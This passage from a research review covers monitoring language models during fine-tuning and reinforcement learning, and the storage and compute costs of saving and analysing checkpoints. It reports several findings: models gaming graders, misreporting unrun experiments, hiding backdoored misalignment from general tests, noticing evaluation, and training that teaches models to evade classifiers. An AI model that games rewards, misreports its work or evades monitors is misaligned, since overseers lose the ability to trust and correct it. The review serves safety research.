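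When fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never went off at any threshold from 5% to 30%. After recalibration, it flagged every safe checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. Its best balance was at 22%, where it missed 21% of misaligned checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. The monitor probably failed because it measures change, and these models had already changed before the run began. Measuring drift from an earlier model known to be safe might help. Either way, the starting model needs its own behavioural test.

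### Monitoring reinforcement learning

All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the training text also changes during the run because the model writes it, so a fixed set of neutral prompts helps separate changes in the model from changes in the text.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a set of measurements for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. On a fixed batch of neutral text, Verma tracks the KL divergence from the original model's predictions and the shift in the residual stream. A further measurement is the routing entropy in each layer:

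H = −Σₑ pₑ log pₑ

Here pₑ is the share of routing that goes to expert e. The entropy falls towards zero if the router sends everything to one expert. Together, the measurements add about 9% overhead to training.

In one run, Verma added noise to the routing to keep the router from relying on a few experts. The average shift in the residual stream was +0.026 at step 50, +0.059 at step 100 and −0.086 at step 125. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a better state. The run doesn't test this explanation, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed high, which shows that the reversal was not a sign of failure. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would have shown the negative shift but not the reversal.

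This result also weakens Verma's proposed rule that a positive shift goes with greater ability. The rule comes from comparing this run, which reached 0.650 accuracy, with a run with a frozen router and a negative shift, which reached 0.555. Verma acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

Another run shows the danger of letting an alarm stop training automatically. Verma stopped it at around step 50 because entropy had fallen below a set limit. Held-out accuracy was 0.586 at that point, and after Verma resumed the run, it rose to 0.645 at step 60 and 0.653 at step 70. Entropy can fall because the model is collapsing onto a few answers or because it has become more confident in good ones. Checking held-out accuracy before stopping would have distinguished the two.

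### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic describes a large-scale alarm for reinforcement learning in its April 2026 system card (a published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. The team trained an SAE on one post-training checkpoint, then picked out features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task).

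The team periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups.

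The filtering is necessary because every feature adds its own false alarms. If a team monitored 50 unrelated features this way, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one false alarm.

In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria. Another exposed a bug that had removed the file deletion tool from the training environment. The model's task involved deleting files, so it emptied them instead while a feature for guilt was active. An alarm that checks single transcripts can catch such cases even if the model's average activations have hardly changed.

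A strongly active feature doesn't always mean the model is about to do something harmful. When the team strengthened a feature for unsafe code in a transcript where the model was searching for credentials, the model searched less and refused more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model stuck to ordinary methods.

The card also compares the pretrained model with the final one. Overeager actions and cheating on tasks increased, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. The team found it hard to trace these changes to particular features, partly because the effects of individual features had often changed during post-training. An alarm calibrated at one checkpoint may therefore give wrong results for the same activation at a later one. The published behavioural comparison covers only these two models, so it doesn't show when the behaviour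 changed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In one case, the model reported results from an experiment it had never run, and the description indicated that its activations represented this fact. The analysis used activations from a single early snapshot, so it doesn't show how this representation developed during training.

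Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the Mythos Preview alarm revealed, but it did not use the feature activations directly as a training signal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model lists "Goodharting" among the risks it considers in training monitoring. A measure generally loses value as independent evidence when it is used as a training target.

The same concern applies to alarms based on a model's behaviour. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It then deployed a classifier in those environments, adapted so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until people review them or an updated classifier is ready.

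### Testing a flagged checkpoint

An alarm's usefulness depends on the behavioural test that follows it. *Knowingly Wrong* describes models, trained by Dubiński and others, that are misaligned only when the prompt contains certain words or resembles the training data. Diluting the harmful data or adding benign training afterwards hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on such prompts. Asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, a method intended to stop it from spreading, had the same effect.

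A team that tests a flagged checkpoint only on general questions could therefore dismiss a correct alarm. The 115 neutral prompts have the same weakness, because they may never activate the hidden behaviour. Adding prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data to both the monitor and the follow-up test would help, although the monitor would then need recalibrating.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. If a flagged checkpoint passes its behavioural tests, a team can check whether features that represent being evaluated were active during them. If they were, repeating the tests with more realistic prompts is safer than dismissing the alarm.

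## Planning the checkpoints and paying for them

A team can only analyse the checkpoints it saved, so it has to choose when to save them before it knows when the model will change. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 13 full checkpoints need about 209 GB of storage, and analysing them takes between a few minutes and two days on one GPU. LoRA checkpoints are more than a thousand times smaller, so a team that trains with LoRA can save every step and decide later which checkpoints to analyse.

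### Choosing when to save

If nothing is known about when the model will change, even spacing is the safest choice because it makes the largest gap as small as possible. With n checkpoints over T steps, each gap is T/(n − 1) steps.

But fine-tuning often changes a model fastest at the start. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps with full fine-tuning. In the reinforcement learning run that Du and colleagues studied, features strengthened mostly in the first 50 of 600 steps. The table compares two ways to place 13 checkpoints in a 120-step run.

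| Schedule | Steps saved | Saves in steps 1–10 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0, 10, 20, …, 120 | 1 | 10 steps |
| Dense early | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64, 80, 100, 120 | 4 | 20 steps |

For full fine-tuning, the dense schedule is clearly better, because with the even schedule the whole rise in drift would fall between two consecutive checkpoints. The choice is less obvious for LoRA. Two of the runs in Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopping study showed no significant misalignment until after step 32 of 40. Because some changes come this late, a schedule that is dense at the start should not leave the end of the run with almost no checkpoints.

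A long run can save checkpoints often at first and less often later. Xu and colleagues describe Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models, which each have 609 checkpoints, saved every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to 2,000, every 100 up to 20,000, and every 1,000 up to 400,000. In their own example with Pythia-410M, they analysed every public checkpoint up to step 22,000 and every fifth one after that.

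The learning rate can also guide the spacing. Under a cosine schedule that falls to zero, the first 26% of the steps account for half of the learning rate summed over all steps, so half of the checkpoints could go there. With a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises, the model hardly changes at first, so the closely spaced checkpoints should start later.

### Extra saves when the weights move

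A cheap measurement can trigger extra saves. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, built such a system to help training recover from crashes. After each step t, it calculates how far the weights W of each layer have moved:

u(t) = mean |W(t) − W(t − 1)| / mean |W(t − 1)|

It adds up these values for each layer. When a layer's total passes about 0.001, it saves that layer and resets the total to zero. The threshold changes with the learning rate, and it also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. This reduced total checkpoint storage by a factor of up to 22.6.

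To recover from a crash, the system combines the latest saved copy of each layer, even if the copies come from different training steps. After a restart, the loss stayed within 0.54% of that of an uninterrupted run. But the combined model never existed during training, so a circuit or probe could behave differently in it. A team that wants to track features should use the trigger to save the whole model.

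The default settings also don't suit short runs. Sun and colleagues turn off selective saving for the first 200 steps, so a 120-step run would end before the first triggered save. Back-and-forth movement in the weights also increases the sum, even when it cancels out, and a large movement in the weights may have little effect on the feature of interest. Movement of the activations on a few fixed prompts, measured every step, is a more relevant trigger.

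Any trigger goes off after the change has begun. To capture the start of the change, a team can keep the last few checkpoints in temporary storage and delete them only if the trigger doesn't go off.

### What to save besides the weights

To repeat a measurement, researchers need the fixed prompts and the measurement settings. To repeat the run, they need the random seeds, the order of the training data, the learning-rate schedule and the exact version of the code.

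*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a good example of such a record. It names the code version and gives separate seeds for SFT and DPO. It also lists two small changes to the published recipe: a different token at the start of each sequence and a lower limit on the length of SFT examples. With separate seeds, the researchers could repeat DPO several times from one fixed SFT model.

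In reinforcement learning, a team should also save the model's answers and their rewards. These take little space compared with the weights, and they let the team repeat the updates without generating the text again.

To resume or branch a run, a team also needs the optimizer state. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. If a run restarts without them, Adam's first step moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate, regardless of its gradient's size. This sudden change could look like a phase change. Sun and colleagues also save the state of the random number generator and the learning-rate schedule.

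### The storage budget

The table shows the storage needed for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions.

| What is saved | Per checkpoint | 13 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 GB | 209 GB |
| Weights and Adam state | 112 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Rank-16 LoRA on the query and value matrices | 14 MB | 177 MB |
| Activations for 1 million tokens, one layer | 8 GB | 106 GB |
| Activations for 1 million tokens, all 32 layers | 262 GB | 3.4 TB |
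| Last-token activations for 115 prompts, all 32 layers | 30 MB | 392 MB |

Model weights usually take 2 bytes each. The full training state takes 14 bytes per parameter: the 2-byte weight, a more precise 4-byte copy of it, and two 4-byte averages for Adam. Since only some checkpoints need to be starting points for new runs, a team could save the full state at four of them and the weights alone at the other nine. That would take about 0.6 TB, compared with 1.5 TB for saving the full state at all thirteen.

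For LoRA, the query matrix in each layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the value matrix has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. At rank 16, the number of trained parameters is

32 layers × 16 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 4,096 + 1,024) ≈ 6.8 million

At 2 bytes each, they take 14 MB. Saving them at every step of a 120-step run would take 1.6 GB, a tenth of the size of one full checkpoint. You would also need to store one copy of the original model.

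The activations of two layers on a million tokens take as much space as the whole model, so for large token sets it is better to keep the weights and recompute the activations when needed. Storing the activations to train a dictionary on 300 million tokens would take 2.5 TB per layer, so researchers normally generate them in batches and discard each batch after use.

Storage becomes a serious problem with many runs or larger models. The trait-monitoring study's 36 full fine-tuning runs produced 468 checkpoints, which would take 7.5 TB at 16 GB each. *ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) estimates that saving the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM every thousand steps of pretraining would take about 33 TB.

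### The cost of analysis

Running a model on text takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, or 16 billion FLOPs per token for this model. The times below assume one GPU that sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second, about 40% of the advertised peak of an Nvidia H100. Ordinary research code may be several times slower.

| Analysis of 13 checkpoints | Tokens processed | FLOPs | GPU time |
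|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, with EAP-IG | 11 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes |
| Frozen SAE, 1 million tokens per checkpoint | 13 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 9 minutes |
| Pooled SAE, 300 million tokens in all | 300 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 hours |
| SAE-Track, 300 million tokens and then 12 × 15 million | 480 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 hours |
| Crosscoder, 300 million tokens at every checkpoint | 3.9 billion | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 43 hours |

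The frozen SAE is quick because someone else has already trained it. The crosscoder takes longest because all 13 checkpoints have to be run on the same 300 million tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the crosscoder would cost about $130 and the pooled SAE about $10. An analysis that needs only layer 16 can stop each pass halfway through the model, which roughly halves these times.

The last three rows leave out the compute for training the dictionary. An SAE with 32,768 features has about 268 million parameters. Training it takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, which adds roughly 10% to the compute needed to run the model.

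Memory is a bigger constraint for crosscoders. A crosscoder with F features, trained on activations of width d from T checkpoints, has 2TdF encoder and decoder parameters, so each extra checkpoint adds as many parameters as another SAE with F features. The table assumes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and Adam state.

| Checkpoints | Parameters, with 32,768 features | Memory for training |
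|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary SAE) | 0.27 billion | 4 GB |
| 2 | 0.54 billion | 9 GB |
| 13 | 3.5 billion | 56 GB |
| 32 | 8.6 billion | 137 GB |

A 13-checkpoint crosscoder of this size barely fits on an 80 GB GPU. With 131,072 features, it would have 14 billion parameters, more than the model it describes. One way to reduce the size is to fit the crosscoder to a smaller object, as *Learning to Read Out* did with the unembedding matrix at 32 checkpoints. The unembedding matrix wouldn't work for the LoRA run above, which trains only the query and value matrices and leaves it unchanged.

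The circuit estimate assumes 1,000 pairs of 50-token prompts. For each pair, EAP-IG with five points between the clean and corrupted activations needs two forward passes and five forward-and-backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to 17 forward passes per pair, or running 850,000 tokens forward through the model per checkpoint.

Testing every edge by patching would take about 74 days per checkpoint. This model has about 1.6 million edges, counting separate query, key and value inputs for each attention head, and each edge needs two runs per prompt. Even with EAP-IG, saving each edge's score on each prompt for later resampling takes about 3 GB per checkpoint at 2 bytes per score.

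### Screening first

A team rarely needs to run the most compute-intensive analysis at every checkpoint. It could run the frozen SAE on all 13, find the interval in which the features of interest changed most, and train a crosscoder on the four checkpoints around it. That would take about 13 hours of GPU time instead of 43. Running the frozen SAE on all 120 steps of the LoRA run would take only about 80 minutes.

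If a property changes once and stays changed, repeatedly halving the search interval finds the exact step among 120 in at most seven measurements. Both this search and a coarse first screening can miss a feature that appears and then disappears.

### Saving only what changed

Compressing each checkpoint separately helps only a little. *Lossless Tensor Compression as Program Synthesis* (2026) shrank ten checkpoints by 34%, from 2.13 TB to 1.41 TB. Neighbouring checkpoints are much more similar to each other than they appear from their individual bits, so storing only the differences can take less space.

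But comparing the weights bit by bit can make a small change look large. In a common 16-bit format, for example, 1 and the next smaller number differ in 11 of their 16 bits. Ashok's method instead converts the weights to integers in order of size, so that neighbouring numbers always differ by one, and then subtracts the previous checkpoint. The size of the difference tends to vary with the size of the weight, so the method uses the old weight's size to predict how many bits the difference will need. The last few bits are close to random and hardly compress.

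The compressed differences between pretraining checkpoints took between 33% and 79% of the space of a full checkpoint. The best result came from BLOOM checkpoints 1,000 steps apart at the very end of pretraining, when updates are small. Ashok tried only one fine-tuned model, a GPT-2, and did not test LoRA, reinforcement learning or optimizer states.

Compression saves only slightly more space per checkpoint when checkpoints are closer together. When Ashok halved the spacing between BLOOM checkpoints from 10,000 to 5,000 steps, the average difference between consecutive checkpoints shrank only from 57% to 53% of a full checkpoint's size. Saving twice as many checkpoints would therefore take about 85% more space. For the 8-billion-parameter model, compression ratios of 33–57% would reduce 13 checkpoints from 209 GB to 79–125 GB.

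### Why reinforcement learning compresses better

The savings can be far greater in reinforcement learning, because most weights don't change from one step to the next at the precision the model uses. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that BF16, the usual 16-bit training format, can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For example, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical learning rate of 0.000003.

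In tests on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same at each step. Sending a 140 MB patch instead of a 14 GB file was therefore enough to recover a 7-billion-parameter model's new weights exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured a similar rate of change in a 30-billion-parameter model, with about 0.75% of weights changing per update at first and less than 0.56% by step 8.

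These systems use patches to send new weights to the machines that generate answers, but the patches could also serve as an archive. If an 8-billion-parameter model compressed equally well, each step would take about 160 MB. Storing every step of a 600-step run would then take about 112 GB, including one full copy of the weights. That is roughly half the space of 13 uncompressed checkpoints.

SFT usually changes far more weights than reinforcement learning does. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared models before and after training and found that typically 0.6–18.8% of BF16 weights were unchanged after SFT, compared with 36–92% after reinforcement learning. This comparison needs only the first and last checkpoints. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the high share of unchanged weights mainly to the low learning rate, so SFT at an equally low rate should compress well too.

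BF16 patches recover the exact weights that the model computes with, which is enough for analysis. Resuming training also requires the more precise copy of the weights, where small updates build up.

A chain of differences is also fragile, because an error in one difference carries over to every later version (*NeMo-DCR*, 2026). Saving a full copy every 50 steps or so limits how far the error spreads. The alternative is to store each difference relative to one base model, as *ZipLLM* (2025) does for fine-tuned models. Each checkpoint can then be recovered on its own, but the differences grow as the model moves away from the base.

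Lossy compression saves more space. *BitSnap* (2025) reports halving the size of optimizer states, partly by rounding their values to 8 bits. This may be acceptable for restarting a run, but rounding the weights in a similar way could hide the small changes between checkpoints that a trajectory is meant to show.

### Measuring during the run, or running it again

A team that already knows what it wants to measure may not need to keep the weights. It can pause training every few steps, run the fixed prompts, and save only the results. When Verma monitored reinforcement learning, measurements of this kind added about 9% to the training time. Saving the last-token activations from every layer takes only 30 MB per checkpoint and lets the team fit new probes later. But without the weights, the team can't try new prompts, steer the model or extract a circuit.

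Replaying the run can recover the missing weights, and for small runs this takes very little compute. Each run in the trait-monitoring study made two passes through 1,000 examples. If the examples averaged 300 tokens, training would process 600,000 tokens. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that would take about 72 seconds on the same GPU, which is less time than reading 13 checkpoints with a frozen SAE.

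For longer runs, it makes more sense to save the full training state occasionally and replay only the interesting stretch. A replay may not match the original exactly, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order and the rounding differences build up. Comparing the replayed weights with the next saved checkpoint shows how far the replay has drifted. If the replay stops early, it should still use the learning-rate schedule of the full run.

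Outsiders can replay a run too if the developer has published the data and code. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's SFT, using the original data order. It provides checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 for studying when the model starts to mention that it is being evaluated. Researchers couldn't tell when during SFT this starts by comparing only the public models from before and after it.

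### Fine-tuning checkpoints that are already public

Many open model families now have one public checkpoint per training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses these checkpoints from OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Tülu 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. *Coopshift* (2026) uses base, SFT and aligned models from seven families, including SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade.

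Checkpoint series from within a single training stage are much rarer. Ravulapalli and Chadha used one of the best, the step-by-step checkpoints from Olmo 3 7B's reinforcement learning on code. Many widely used models have no public intermediate checkpoints. In a table of public pretraining checkpoints, Xu and colleagues list none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3.

Public checkpoints need to be checked before use. Ravulapalli and Chadha had to leave out Pythia-2.8B because some of its checkpoints contained duplicate weights, which would have looked like a period with no change. Comparing the files' hashes, short codes calculated from their contents, reveals duplicates in minutes. *Answering in the User's Variety* records the hash of each version used, so that others can find the same files if the developer later replaces them.

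Model names can also be misleading. According to *Coopshift*, the SFT version of InternLM2-7B was trained from InternLM2-Base-7B, not from InternLM2-7B, which had additional pretraining. Comparing the SFT model with InternLM2-7B would mix the effects of that pretraining with those of SFT.

Some published checkpoints are made by averaging the weights of several models rather than saved during a training run. *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* lists "APO soup" among its post-training stages, and "soup" usually means such an average. A merged model can be worth studying, but it belongs on a plot of the training trajectory only if it is labeled as a merge.
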